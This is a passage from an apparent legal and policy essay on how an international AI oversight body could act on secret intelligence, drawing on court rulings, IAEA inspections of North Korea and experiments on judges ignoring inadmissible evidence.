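Five of the dissenters, including the court's president, argued in a joint opinion that telling someone he is suspected of corruption doesn't reveal how the intelligence service found out. They added that silence doesn't keep a guilty official off his guard, because losing his clearance has already warned him. They also objected that a judge who has to look for holes in the secret case ends up acting as the absent party's lawyer. And since the intelligence service decides what goes into the file, a judge might never discover that someone had fabricated part of it.

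They contrasted Regner's treatment with that of Tariq, a British immigration officer who also lost his clearance. Tariq learned that police had arrested his cousin over terrorism and that the authorities feared someone might pressure him to help smuggle items past border checks. In 2011 most of the UK Supreme Court's judges considered this enough for his defence. That information fits in a sentence or two, and it is hard to see why the Czech authorities could not have given Regner something similar.

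Another dissenter, András Sajó, pointed out that the Czech judges had read only a summary of the intelligence service's conclusions. The service had never passed on the underlying file, so the judges' "unlimited access" did not include the material that might have shown the conclusions to be wrong. If a trigger body relied on this kind of review, its judges would need the original transcript of the engineers' conversation.

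The court has since become less tolerant of secret material. In 2020 it ruled on Romania's expulsion of two foreign students in *Case of Muhammad and Muhammad v. Romania*. Yudkivska, Motoc and Paczolay (2020) dissented because they thought the majority had departed substantially from *Regner* and moved towards the views of the judges who had dissented in that case.

### Thailand, H-Beams

The endorsement of secret evidence is much more direct in trade law. In the 1990s Thailand imposed extra duties on Polish H-beams, which are steel beams for construction. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow such duties if foreign companies are dumping goods, which roughly means exporting them at unfairly low prices, and if the dumping injures the importing country's industry. The finding of injury must rest on "positive evidence" and an "objective examination".

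In June 1997 the Polish exporters asked Thailand for the confidential facts behind its finding of injury, and Thailand refused. Poland took the dispute to the WTO. The WTO panel, the equivalent of a trial court, held that the reasoning and facts behind such a finding must be visible in documents the parties had access to.

In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body reversed this, holding that "positive" and "objective" describe the quality of the evidence, not who has seen it. An authority investigating dumping must base its finding on all the information it collects, both confidential and public, and a WTO panel reviewing that finding must also consider the confidential facts. On this reading, a fact that one side has never seen can help support a binding finding, and the rule on injury requires no gist or special advocate.

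The ruling is narrower than it first appears. Two other articles of the same agreement require authorities to give the parties a full opportunity to defend themselves, to tell them the essential facts before the final decision, and to publish the reasons for it. The Appellate Body called these protections very important but did not apply them, because Poland had drafted its claim under one article too vaguely and had made no claim under the other. It expressly declined to say that Thailand had met the requirements of either article. It also noted, on another of Poland's claims, that Poland's complaint may have been less precise because Poland lacked access to the confidential facts.

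The secret facts also did not help Thailand defend its duties. The panel had found violations using only the disclosed evidence, and the WTO judges left those findings in place.

There are good reasons to allow this much secrecy in trade cases. An authority deciding whether imports have injured an industry needs local companies' profits, costs and sales, and the people asking to see those figures are the companies' competitors. If the authority disclosed them, rivals could use them to set prices, and companies might stop supplying them. The accused exporter can also defend itself reasonably well without them. The agreement lists fifteen economic factors that every authority must evaluate, including sales, output, market share and wages, so the exporter knows what the secret figures measure. It can offer public statistics or argue that a recession caused the losses.

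Part of this reasoning applies to AI. Suppose the trigger body sets its limit by comparing models from several developers and keeps each developer's results secret from the others. A developer can dispute its own score and the method of comparison without seeing its rivals' results. The case for secrecy is as strong here as it is for steel producers, and the WTO's approach would work well.

An intercepted conversation is different because it concerns the laboratory's own conduct. The Polish exporters had no special knowledge of the Thai producers' accounts, so showing them the figures would have corrected relatively few errors. But the laboratory may be the only party able to explain what the engineers meant, so hiding the accusation from it removes the best way to find errors.

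### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

The most relevant recent case, the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Selimi v. Albania* (2025), involved secrets from foreign governments. A Supreme Court judge lost his post when Albania vetted all its judges for corruption and links to organised crime. The official report he received was so heavily redacted that one passage accused him of inappropriate contact with a person whose name was missing. Near the end of the investigation, international observers sent the vetting commission a finding based on "reliable and credible foreign government confidential sources", along with documents that the judge never saw.

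That finding was fairly specific. It named a man involved in organised crime and alleged that in the first half of 2015 the judge had tried to stop the man's extradition to Italy. The commission then required the judge to prove otherwise. He objected that he did not know where or how he had supposedly intervened, and that nobody had established whether the source wanted revenge. He had also asked the commission to appoint someone to examine the classified material on his behalf, apparently without success.

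The commission also had some open evidence. Insurance records showed that the judge had used a car belonging to a man widely known as the suspect's driver. The judge said the owner was a distant relative who drove for a company executive, and that his wife had occasionally needed a lift to work. The commission decided that this explanation did not disprove the observers' finding. A borrowed car proves very little by itself, and it seems to have looked incriminating largely because of the secret information.

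The European court found a violation in November 2025, and the judgment became final in March 2026. The vetting bodies had not told the judge enough about the essential facts behind the allegations, and nothing else in the procedure made up for that. So a gist that names an associate, a period and a motive can still give too little detail, at least when the accused has to disprove the allegations and has no special advocate.

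The Court of Justice of the European Union also confirmed its position in a judgment of 16 July. According to its press release, *EU citizenship* (2026), Hungary had ordered a former professional footballer to leave and banned him for ten years, although he had a Hungarian partner and two Hungarian children. A security office had called him a threat without giving reasons. Its opinion bound the immigration authority, which had not seen the secret information either.

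The court held that the man must learn the essence of the grounds and be able to use it in his defence. A public prosecutor's access to the file was not a sufficient safeguard, because the prosecutor could not disclose it for the man's benefit. EU law does not require the Hungarian judges to have the power to declassify the file, but they must be able to draw conclusions from the authorities' refusal to disclose it and to rule on the open material alone. The Council of Europe's *European Court of Human Rights rules against Hungary in expulsion case* describes another case Hungary lost, in which the family never had access to the classified information.

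The footballer's case adds to the difficulty that Kadi's case raised for enforcing a halt. If a treaty required national regulators to obey the trigger body without seeing its reasons, a regulator in the EU would be in much the same position as the Hungarian immigration authority.

### Do higher stakes mean less secret evidence?

One might expect courts to accept more secrecy when the affected party has less to lose. The table lists the main cases roughly from the highest stakes to the lowest.

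| Case | At stake | What the affected party learned | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and Others (2009) | Years of detention | From dates and places to bare claims of membership | Fair for five men, unfair for four |
| ZZ (2013) | Return to the country where he had lived with his family | Little, and nothing on the critical issues | He must learn the essence |
| Selimi (2025) | A Supreme Court judge's career | An associate's name, a rough date and the alleged favour | Unfair |
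| Regner (2017) | A security clearance and a senior post | Nothing | Fair |
| H-Beams (2001) | Extra duties on steel | Not the confidential facts | The rule on injury allows it |

The top and bottom of the table fit the theory. Courts required the most disclosure for detention and the least for trade duties, and the judges in *A and Others* and *Regner* said that the nature of the case affected what fairness required.

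Stakes explain the middle cases less well. Selimi and Regner both lost senior public posts. Selimi knew much more about the accusation than Regner did, yet only Selimi won. The burden of proof on Selimi and the eight years between the rulings may each explain part of this. Stakes also cannot explain the different results in *A and Others*, because all nine men faced the same kind of detention. The open allegations were more specific against some of them than against others.

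Cases about companies weaken the theory further. In July 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) ruled on the case of a company that had lost its clearance to handle classified information because of material it could not see. Nobody's liberty was at stake, but the court required that the company be told the essence of the grounds. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Aydoğan and Dara Radyo Televizyon Yayıncılık Anonim Şirketi v. Turkey*, a broadcaster needed a security clearance to get a licence. The court criticised the Turkish judges for relying on documents that the broadcaster had not received even in summary.

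Courts therefore seem to require more detail when the stakes are higher, but recent European rulings require disclosure of at least the essence of the accusation even when only a business is at risk. These rulings do not bind the United States or China. American law has a comparable principle for the most serious cases. The US Supreme Court held in 2004 that a citizen detained as an enemy combatant must be told the factual basis for his detention and have a fair chance to rebut it, but that ruling gives little indication of what a company could demand.

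The judges in *A and Others* accepted that there was an emergency threatening the life of the nation and a strong public interest in protecting intelligence sources, but they still ruled for the four men who could not answer the case against them. A government might similarly argue that the danger from an AI model is so great that ordinary fairness has to give way. Even after an emergency halt, though, the laboratory should learn at the hearing which model, site, period and limit the accusation concerns. If the provider won't allow this disclosure, the trigger body should decide the case without the intercept.

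## What a body can do when a lead yields no evidence it may show

Suppose the trigger body believes the tip about the two engineers but cannot prove what it suggests. The laboratory may have refused to let inspectors in, or deleted the training logs before they arrived. Or the recording may be the only proof, and the state that made it will not release it. The body still has to decide what to do, and the training may continue while it decides.

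What the body can conclude about a laboratory depends on why the lead yielded no evidence it may show. If the laboratory refuses entry, the body can discuss the refusal openly and hold it against the laboratory. Logs may have been deleted to cover something up or on a routine schedule. But if the provider withholds its recording, the laboratory played no part in that decision, so the body has no reason to think worse of it.

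### Six responses

From the mildest for the affected party to the most severe, the body can:

1. **Close the file.** It should still keep a record of the tip. If the same story arrives through an ally two years later, someone has to notice that it is not a second source.
2. **Keep watching.** Inspectors bring forward a routine visit or check electricity use more often, without accusing anyone.
3. **Ask the provider to declassify.** The provider might release one sentence or a blurred image, or let a small group see the original.
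4. **Draw an inference from refusal.** The body treats the locked door as evidence of what is behind it.
5. **Impose a temporary measure.** It orders the laboratory to preserve its records or pause training for a set number of days.
6. **Make the finding on secret material.** It rules that the violation happened, with safeguards such as a gist and a special advocate.

The body does not have to try these options in sequence. In an urgent case, it might order a pause and ask for declassification on the same day.

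### The minefield in the Corfu Channel

The leading case on inference is the first that the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, heard. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters between the mainland and the Greek island of Corfu, and 44 men died. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 recently laid mines there. Britain could not show who had laid them, because any direct proof was in another country.

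In *The Corfu Channel Case* (ICJ, 1949), Britain made three allegations, each more modest than the last. It said that Albania had laid the mines, that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's agreement, and that Albania must have known about them, whoever laid them.

Britain offered no evidence for the first. For the second it relied on Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, who testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships a few days before the explosions. The judges sent experts to the port to check his account. They decided that what he had seen did not prove where the mines went, and that what other people had told him was only an allegation. They held that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" required more certainty.

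The third allegation succeeded. The judges held that a state does not necessarily know everything that happens in its waters, and that control of them does not shift the burden of proof. But because a victim state often cannot get direct proof from inside another state's territory, they said it should have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Britain could therefore rely on indirect evidence, but the inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

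The judges relied on two sets of facts, the first of which was Albania's behaviour. Albania had watched the strait closely, fired towards British cruisers in May and told its lookouts to report every movement. After the British found the minefield, Albania protested about the minesweepers but not about the mines, and it opened no investigation.

The other was what the lookouts could have seen. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. The court's experts tested whether lookouts would have noticed by sending a blacked-out motor ship past one of the lookout posts on a moonless night. Observers heard its engine from 1,800 metres away and saw it at 570 metres.

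The court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. Judge Zoričić dissented. He pointed out that the experts had assumed normal weather, although nobody knew when the mines were laid or what the weather was then. He also thought that the silence of a new and inexperienced government proved little. The same caution would apply to a young company that responds badly to its first accusation.

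The case gives a trigger body only limited support. The British had already found the mines, so the judges had to infer only that Albania knew about them. They also had access, since Albania let the experts run their night test from its coast. By this standard, a trigger body could fairly infer that a laboratory's managers knew about a training run that inspectors had already found. To infer that an unseen run took place, it would need facts from outside the laboratory, such as chip purchases and a pattern of electricity use that nothing else plausibly explains.

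The ICJ still uses a demanding test for inferences about the gravest charges. On 19 November it ruled that Myanmar had violated the Genocide Convention in its treatment of the Rohingya minority (AFP, *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya*, 2026). The test required genocidal intent to be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. Klamberg notes that the judges agreed on this test but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed (*The Only Reasonable Inference*, 2026). He wants courts to ask whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation, and then whether that explanation excludes the alleged one.

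Both questions would be useful in AI inspections. If a laboratory says that its chips were running a weather simulation, inspectors can ask for the weather data and the customer's name. But even if the simulation was genuine, the laboratory could also have done a training run on the same chips in the same month.

### Britain's missing orders

Albania in turn accused Britain of provocation. A British captain's report on Albanian coastal defences mentioned naval orders known as XCU, and the court asked to see them. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders.

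The judges held that they could not draw from this refusal any conclusion that differed from the one the ships' actions supported. The ships had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position, and did not open fire even after the explosions. The court found, by fourteen votes to two, that their passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

Britain eventually released the orders, and Carty (2004), in *The Corfu Channel Case*, compared them with the government's internal letters. The Attorney General, Hartley Shawcross, had written that the navy was "trailing our coats", that is, daring the Albanians to fire. The Foreign Office's legal adviser wrote that the orders might give the impression, which he said was true, that the main purpose was to see whether Albania would shoot and to hit back hard if it did.

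Carty concludes that the officials were worried about losing the case, not about security. The Admiralty thought it safer to let the court infer British intentions from the ships' conduct, which the court did. The concealment was probably unnecessary, because the judges accepted that Britain could lawfully use the passage to test Albania's attitude.

The court thus held Albania's silence against it but not Britain's refusal. It had some reason to treat them differently, since Albania's silence fitted the other evidence against it, while in Britain's case the judges could also consider how the ships had behaved. But the approach rewarded Britain for withholding a damaging document.

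A provider could claim secrecy to hide a weakness in the tip it gives a trigger body. Someone with security clearance should therefore read the original before the body accepts that claim. If the provider refuses to allow this, the body should not use the tip as evidence.

The ICJ was similarly reluctant to press for documents in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Bosnia asked it to order Serbia to disclose records of its Supreme Defence Council, parts of which were blacked out, but the court did not. Bosnia's lawyer says in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* that the judges told him they had enough evidence. The court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat Al-Khasawneh, dissented. According to the ICJ's summary of his opinion (2007), the court should have required unedited copies and, if Serbia did not provide them, drawn inferences more freely.

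His order of steps is sensible, because a body cannot tell whether the other side will refuse to hand over a particular document until it formally demands that document.

Corfu also involved evidence taken by force. Britain had swept the strait for mines without Albania's consent, arguing that someone might otherwise remove them. The judges unanimously found that this violated Albania's sovereignty, and warned that only the most powerful states could use a right to take evidence this way. Yet they relied on the mines that the sweep had found. A state that hacked into a laboratory to copy its logs could likewise hope that a trigger body would rely on them even if it ruled the hack unlawful, so the treaty creating that body should settle in advance whether such logs are admissible.

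### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992, and the country declared its nuclear material in May. It said it had extracted a few grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel in a 1970s experiment, and a small amount more in 1990, during the only run of a plant it was still building. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and waste from that run and found that they did not match. Analysis of the samples suggested that there had been several runs.

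In a briefing to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993), Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, compared the declared plutonium and waste to two gloves from different pairs. There should therefore be two more gloves somewhere, which would be undeclared plutonium and undeclared waste. The analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

Producing a kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the waste is much harder to hide than the plutonium. A third party had given the agency information about where the waste might be. In September 1992, North Korea let officials briefly visit two sites. The officials became convinced that one had nothing to do with nuclear work, and the agency lost interest in it. At the other, they saw what looked like a one-storey military building. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed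 a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed people covering a separate site with earth and planting trees on it.

North Korea refused further visits, saying the sites were military and objecting to the agency's use of third-party information. The agency answered that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites.

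On 9 February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of an undeclared site for the first time. Later that month its staff showed the Board the satellite pictures in a closed session. The Board decided, without a vote, that access was "essential and urgent" and asked for a report within a month. In March, North Korea refused again and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

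The Board ruled on 1 April. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gives the basis for each part of the decision. The table separates that basis from the suspicions behind the decision.

| Conclusion | What it rested on | Did the Board make this finding? |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea was violating its safeguards agreement | Refusal of access to sites and information | Yes |
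| The agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons | The mismatched samples, and the refusal that left them unexplained | Yes |
| Two particular sites held nuclear waste | Mainly satellite pictures | No, though it demanded access to them |
| North Korea had undeclared plutonium | Samples | No |

The violation was therefore easy to prove from North Korea's own letters. But the intelligence was more than a lead, because the Board had seen the pictures when it declared access urgent, and North Korea's rejection of that demand became part of the violation. The case did not depend wholly on the pictures, since the samples gave the agency its own reason to look for hidden waste.

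The ruling did not get the inspectors into the two sites. In 1994 they could do only limited work. The IAEA reported that North Korea allowed some of the measures it had first blocked, as "a special exception" in view of its talks with the United States. In a statement circulated by the United Nations (1994), North Korea maintained that these inspections could check only what had happened since February 1993.

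A deal with the United States that year froze North Korea's plutonium programme, and inspectors stayed in the country to monitor the freeze. Eight years later the IAEA still could not verify the 1992 declaration. Monitoring was worthwhile while the freeze lasted, but it could not show how much plutonium North Korea already had. The country tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

### What a refusal proves

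Innocent laboratories may also refuse an inspection, for instance to protect trade secrets or military contracts. A refusal is therefore strong evidence of a violation only if few innocent laboratories would refuse the same request.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a laboratory has crossed the limit. If 90% of violators and 30% of innocent laboratories would refuse an inspection, a refusal raises the probability only to 25%. Suppose the body instead offers to run its tests on the laboratory's own machines and take away only the scores. If 90% of violators still refuse but only 5% of innocent laboratories do, a refusal raises the probability to 67%.

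A body can learn more from a refusal if it first makes its request easier to accept. In March 1993, for example, the IAEA offered to discuss arrangements that would protect North Korea's military secrets but still let inspectors take samples. North Korea continued to refuse, which made its claim that it was refusing for military reasons less convincing.

Even 67% is well short of Corfu's "no room for reasonable doubt", so the body should make two separate findings. The first is that the laboratory refused access, which the body can prove to almost any standard from its own correspondence with the laboratory. That finding could justify stopping the laboratory's training until it lets the inspectors in. The second, that the laboratory crossed the limit, could have consequences that last much longer, such as an order to delete the model, and should require evidence about the model itself.

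The penalty for refusing an inspection also has to be set in relation to the penalty for a proven violation. If a laboratory is only fined for refusing but loses its model for a proven violation, a guilty laboratory will refuse and pay the fine. A halt that lasts as long as the refusal avoids this problem, and an innocent laboratory can end it at any time by letting inspectors in.

But a rival state could exploit such a rule by inventing a tip about the laboratory's most sensitive building, hoping the laboratory will refuse access. The body could guard against this by demanding access only when it has grounds of its own, as the IAEA had with its samples. Alternatively, the treaty could let the body make a set number of inspections each year without giving a reason. Inspectors could then follow up a tip without revealing that there was one, and a refusal would be a violation whether or not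 the tip was true.

### A temporary order on secret material

Courts often make temporary orders on less proof than a final ruling needs. Before the ICJ orders provisional measures, it asks whether the rights at stake are plausible and whether there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. It does not have to decide whether the accused state broke the law. In January 2020 it used this power to order Myanmar to prevent acts of genocide against the Rohingya and to preserve evidence.

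The order against Myanmar is a good precedent for a lower standard, but a weaker one for relying on secret information, because Myanmar could answer the case for the order at a public hearing. The Board's "essential and urgent" decision on North Korea is a closer precedent for secrecy, since the members had seen intelligence in a closed session. But the Board demanded only access and did not require North Korea to stop anything.

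How low the standard can go depends on what the order costs an innocent laboratory. An order to preserve logs costs very little, so a credible tip should be enough. A pause costs more. If wrongly pausing an innocent laboratory costs $C$, and failing to pause a guilty one causes harm $H$, a pause is worth ordering when the probability $p$ of a violation satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}.$$

Suppose a week's pause does one unit of harm if the suspicion is wrong and prevents four units if it is right. The body then needs a probability above 20% to justify the pause. The tip from the earlier examples, with its factor of four, raises a 10% suspicion to 31%, so the tip alone would justify a week. A 26-week pause would do 26 units of harm if the suspicion is wrong, so the body would need a probability of 87%, far above the 31% it has with the tip.

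The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the harm from a dangerous model this precisely. Someone who thinks the model could kill millions of people will set $H$ so high that almost any rumour justifies almost any pause. A treaty should therefore fix in advance the maximum length of a pause based on secret material, so that the body doesn't have to settle the value of $H$ during an emergency.

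### How temporary orders become permanent

Repeating the same calculation each week can turn a short pause into a long one. At the end of the first week, the loss from another week again seems to be only one unit, so the 31% tip again seems sufficient. After 25 such extensions, the laboratory has lost half a year on evidence that could not have justified a half-year order.

A body deciding whether to extend a pause should consider the pause's total burden and what the inspectors have learned. If a week of unobstructed inspection had a 50% chance of uncovering a real violation and found nothing, the probability of a violation falls from 31% to 18%, and the pause should end. If the laboratory obstructed the inspectors, their failure to find anything is only weak evidence of its innocence. The body can then extend the pause because of the obstruction, which the laboratory knows about and can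 stop.

Officials also have personal reasons to extend an order. An official who lifts a pause may be blamed if the model later causes a disaster, while few people will notice the harm done by one more week of delay. A provider whose companies compete with the laboratory also has little reason to hurry.

Even courts with strict procedures let temporary orders run for years. The ICJ's final ruling in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) came nearly seven years after its temporary order to Myanmar, and the court had to examine whether Myanmar had complied in the meantime. In 2022 the court ordered Russia to halt its use of force in Ukraine. In February 2024 it declined to assess the legality of the hostilities, but the order was still in place, according to *Ukraine v. Russia Verdicts Produce Limited Results*, an analysis from PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute. PISM noted that the ruling might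 prompt the court to lift the order. Long orders do little harm when they forbid something already illegal, but a pause in training may forbid something lawful, so the delay matters much more.

An expiry date helps only if extending the order is harder than making it. The treaty could require different officials to decide on any extension, cap the total length of extensions, and require new evidence that the laboratory can see, which could include evidence of obstruction. It should also forbid the body from issuing another order based on the same tip.

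If the pause ends without such evidence, the body can close the file, keep watching or rule on the secret material. It should rule on that material only if the provider lets the laboratory learn the essence of the accusation and the material meets the full standard of proof for a final finding. The body should then state openly that its ruling depends on secret material, so that governments asked to enforce it know what they are relying on.

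## Whether decision-makers can disregard secret information they have seen

When a body leaves a tip out of its ruling, its members have usually read the tip already and must reason as if they had not. Courts often ask judges to do this, as the EU's top court did in Kadi's case for secret documents that the authorities withhold without good reason. Experiments suggest that even experienced judges often fail, so some legal systems try to keep the information away from the people who decide.

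### How much a tip can change

Earlier examples described a tip as four times as likely if an allegation is true as if it is false. That factor is the tip's likelihood ratio. A tip with a ratio of 1 is worthless, because it is equally likely either way. A body can update its odds with the ratio of a tip, a test result or a document:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

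If decision-makers start with a 10% chance that a laboratory has crossed the limit, the odds are 1 to 9. Inspection evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises the odds to 8 to 9 (47%), and an independent secret tip with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises them to 40 to 9 (82%). If the standard of proof is 75%, the finding of a violation depends on the tip, even if the written ruling discusses only the inspection.

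The standard of proof also determines how much harm a partly disregarded tip can do. To get from 47% to a 75% standard, panel members would have to give the tip a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, which is most of its real strength. But if the violation only has to be more likely than not, a ratio of 1.2 is enough, since it raises the probability to 52%. A panel member who sincerely believes she has put the tip out of her mind could easily still give it that much weight.

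Bad record-keeping can have a larger effect than bad memory. The tip alone would raise the probability from 10% to 36%. If two allied intelligence services pass on the same intercept and the panel counts it as two independent reports, the probability appears to be 74%. The panel may be badly wrong in this way even if it has followed every rule about evidence.

Selective reporting of tests can also mislead a panel. In the earlier example, twenty tests had a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm at an innocent laboratory. Learning that at least one test raised an alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.6, even if a guilty laboratory would always set one off. This raises a 10% probability of guilt to at most 15%. A panel that sees the alarming result without the other nineteen might give it a likelihood ratio of 8 and put the probability at 47%.

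### Where judges failed and where they succeeded

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested 265 American judges at five training conferences. The judges read short invented cases and decided them alone. For each case, some judges read a version without the forbidden information and others read a version with it. In most of the cases, the second group first had to rule whether the information was admissible. Any large difference between the groups' decisions should come from the information.

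The table compares judges who never saw the information with judges who saw it and should have ignored it.

| Forbidden information | Decision without it | Decision after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| An injured man's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average award of $1.4 million | $612,000 |
| The same man's demand for $10 million | Average award of $808,000 | $2.2 million |
| A plaintiff's damaging admission to his lawyer | 56% ruled for him | 29% |
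| The sexual history of a woman who reported a rape | 49% convicted the defendant | 20% |
| An injured man's old fraud convictions | Average award of $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use | 78 months in prison | 86 months on average |
| Drugs and a murder weapon found in a car search | 24% found grounds for the search | 28% |
| A confession that police obtained after refusing a suspect a lawyer | 18% convicted | 21% |

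The judges failed to disregard the information in most of these cases, although the effect of the fraud convictions was only marginally significant. The last two rows show no significant difference.

The scenario closest to lead-only terms involves a broken promise. Prosecutors had agreed not to use what a cooperating convicted drug offender told them against him. He revealed that he had helped make methamphetamine and that a 15-year-old girl had often tried it, and the prosecutors then asked for a longer sentence because of this. Thirteen of the fifteen judges who read this version refused the request, but seven of those thirteen still gave more than the minimum sentence. In the comparison group, the researchers excluded one judge who went below the minimum, and the other twelve all gave the minimum. The information therefore influenced some judges' sentences even though they had ruled against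 using it.

Ruling evidence inadmissible may do little to stop it from influencing a judge. In one case put to judges, a consultant was suing a film studio over a producer credit that he said it had promised him. On a tape of a conversation with his lawyer, he admitted that he had never asked for the credit. The judges had to listen to the tape to decide whether it was confidential. Of those who ruled it confidential, 29% found for the consultant, compared with 25% of those who admitted it as evidence. Only twelve judges admitted the tape, so the comparison is rough. Some judges recognised the difficulty of disregarding what they had heard and said they would withdraw from the case, including one who added a "recuse self" box to the form and ticked it.

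The two successes are harder to explain. In the confession case, the suspect had described details of the robbery that only the robber was likely to know, yet the judges who excluded his confession acquitted him about as often as judges who never saw it. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may be more careful when a higher court is likely to review their decision closely. Judges in the car search case may also have relied on a rule of thumb, such as distrusting an officer's claim that he smelled drugs, which gives the same answer whatever the search finds. If either explanation is right, a panel should do better when it applies a specific written test and has to justify the result to a reviewer who has not seen the tip.

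"Success" here means only that the researchers found no large effect. The car search experiment had an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, but only about a 20% chance of detecting one of 10 points. In a close case, a 10-point difference would be enough to change a trigger body's ruling.

Perhaps the judges could have ignored the information but chose not to because they wanted a just result. Wistrich and colleagues think this is less likely, since awarding less after a low demand and more after a high one serves no obvious idea of justice. The possibility still matters for AI, because a panel member who reads a credible report of a dangerous model may not want to disregard it.

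### Jurors and fingerprint examiners

Jurors have been studied much more extensively. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not remove the effect. The remaining effect was small but robust, according to a passage quoted in *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025).

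Whether jurors follow an instruction to disregard evidence depends partly on the reason the judge gives. Steblay and colleagues found that jurors may comply better if the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible. But when the evidence favoured the prosecution, the instruction worked less well if the judge said only that it was obtained illegally. In a 1997 experiment by Kassin and Sommers, quoted in the legal blog post *Effective?* (2019), jurors disregarded evidence when the judge called it unreliable but not when the judge excluded it on a technicality.

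A trigger body would often have both kinds of reason for disregarding a tip. A panel member who is told that the provider has not consented may think this a technicality and privately decide that the tip is true anyway. Telling her that the laboratory has had no chance to explain the conversation gives her a reason to doubt what the tip appears to show. The body should give this second reason whenever it applies.

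An intercepted conversation is also memorable. *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence* (Karam and Warner, 2009) reports two experiments in which jurors ignored inadmissible evidence if it was neutral but not if it was unusual. A panel might therefore disregard a tip about an electricity bill more easily than a recording of two engineers discussing a hidden training run. The more recent *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* describes a test of four remedies, including making jurors suspicious of the evidence and asking them to commit to disregarding it.

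Technical expertise doesn't solve the problem either. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. The examiners did not recognise the prints. A colleague told them that this was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, but that they should ignore this and judge only the prints. Three now said the prints did not match, one said he could not tell, and one stood by the original match. Five is a very small sample, but each examiner's new judgment was compared with their own earlier one, so differences in skill between examiners cannot explain the changes.

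In 2011 Dror and the geneticist Greg Hampikian ran a similar test on a DNA mixture from a real rape case. The original analysts knew that another suspect had implicated the man whose DNA they were comparing, and they concluded that he could have contributed to the mixture. Seventeen other analysts examined the same data without that background. Only one agreed, while twelve excluded him and four found the data inconclusive.

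### How far this applies to an international panel

None of these experiments involved classified intelligence or international officials. The participants usually read a short summary, while a trigger body's panel would study a case for days and see much more evidence, which might weaken the tip's influence. Its members would also deliberate together, and Wistrich and colleagues cite some evidence that group discussion helps jurors disregard what they are supposed to, though the findings are mixed. The panel would have to give written reasons, which an appeal body could check against the open evidence.

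Other differences make the task harder for a panel. A judge deciding a hypothetical car accident case has no stake in the result, but a panel member from a country whose AI companies compete with the laboratory might. An intelligence agency's reputation could also give its tip more authority than an anonymous witness would have in court. A false acquittal in these experiments did no harm, while a panel member might think that wrongly clearing a laboratory would be catastrophic.

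The experiments therefore can't show how often a trigger body would decide a case wrongly, but they make it unreasonable to assume that experienced officials can ignore a tip merely because they promise to. The body should have to show that it has dealt with this problem, and two lines of court cases offer different ways of doing so.

### Opening a case without using the information as proof

Competition law provides a precedent. Spain's competition authority accused a banking association and several banks of breaking Spanish law on restrictive practices. The banks objected that the authority had acted on information they had given the European Commission. They had supplied it in answers to the Commission's questions and in a form seeking the Commission's approval. EU rules required the Commission to send national authorities copies of such forms and the most important documents.

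In *Dirección General de Defensa de la Competencia v Asociación Española de Banca* (1992), usually called Spanish Banks, the European Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use unpublished information that companies had given the European Commission as evidence. The authorities did not have to suffer "acute amnesia", however, and could consider the information when deciding whether to open a case, then prove the facts with evidence obtained under national law. The Spanish government had worried that a company could put a fact beyond the reach of national law by mentioning it to the Commission. The court answered that authorities could not use the Commission's documents but could prove the same fact another way.

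The court reasoned in part that companies should know why an authority is questioning them, and that the authority should keep to that purpose. Companies that filed the form also took a risk by revealing their agreements, and in return the Commission could not fine them for later conduct that stayed within what they had described. That protection would be worth much less if Spain could use the form to punish them. An AI developer that voluntarily reports a dangerous test result to one regulator would similarly worry that other regulators could use the report against it.

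The ruling allows less than lead-only terms usually do. The Spanish authority could use the information only to decide whether to open a case, and could not rely on it during a preliminary investigation. Under the same rule, a trigger body could open an inquiry because of an intercept but apparently could not cite it to justify searching a particular data centre. An official who has read a company's own description of an agreement also knows which documents to ask for, and the court did not explain how anyone would check whether the official had used that knowledge.

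### Proving an independent source

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) is stricter and addresses that problem. The government can force witnesses to testify about their own possible crimes if it promises not to use the testimony against them. The court held that the promise must also cover anything the government derives from the testimony, so prosecutors cannot use the testimony even as an "investigatory lead". If they later charge the witness, they must prove that all their evidence comes from a legitimate source wholly independent of the testimony.

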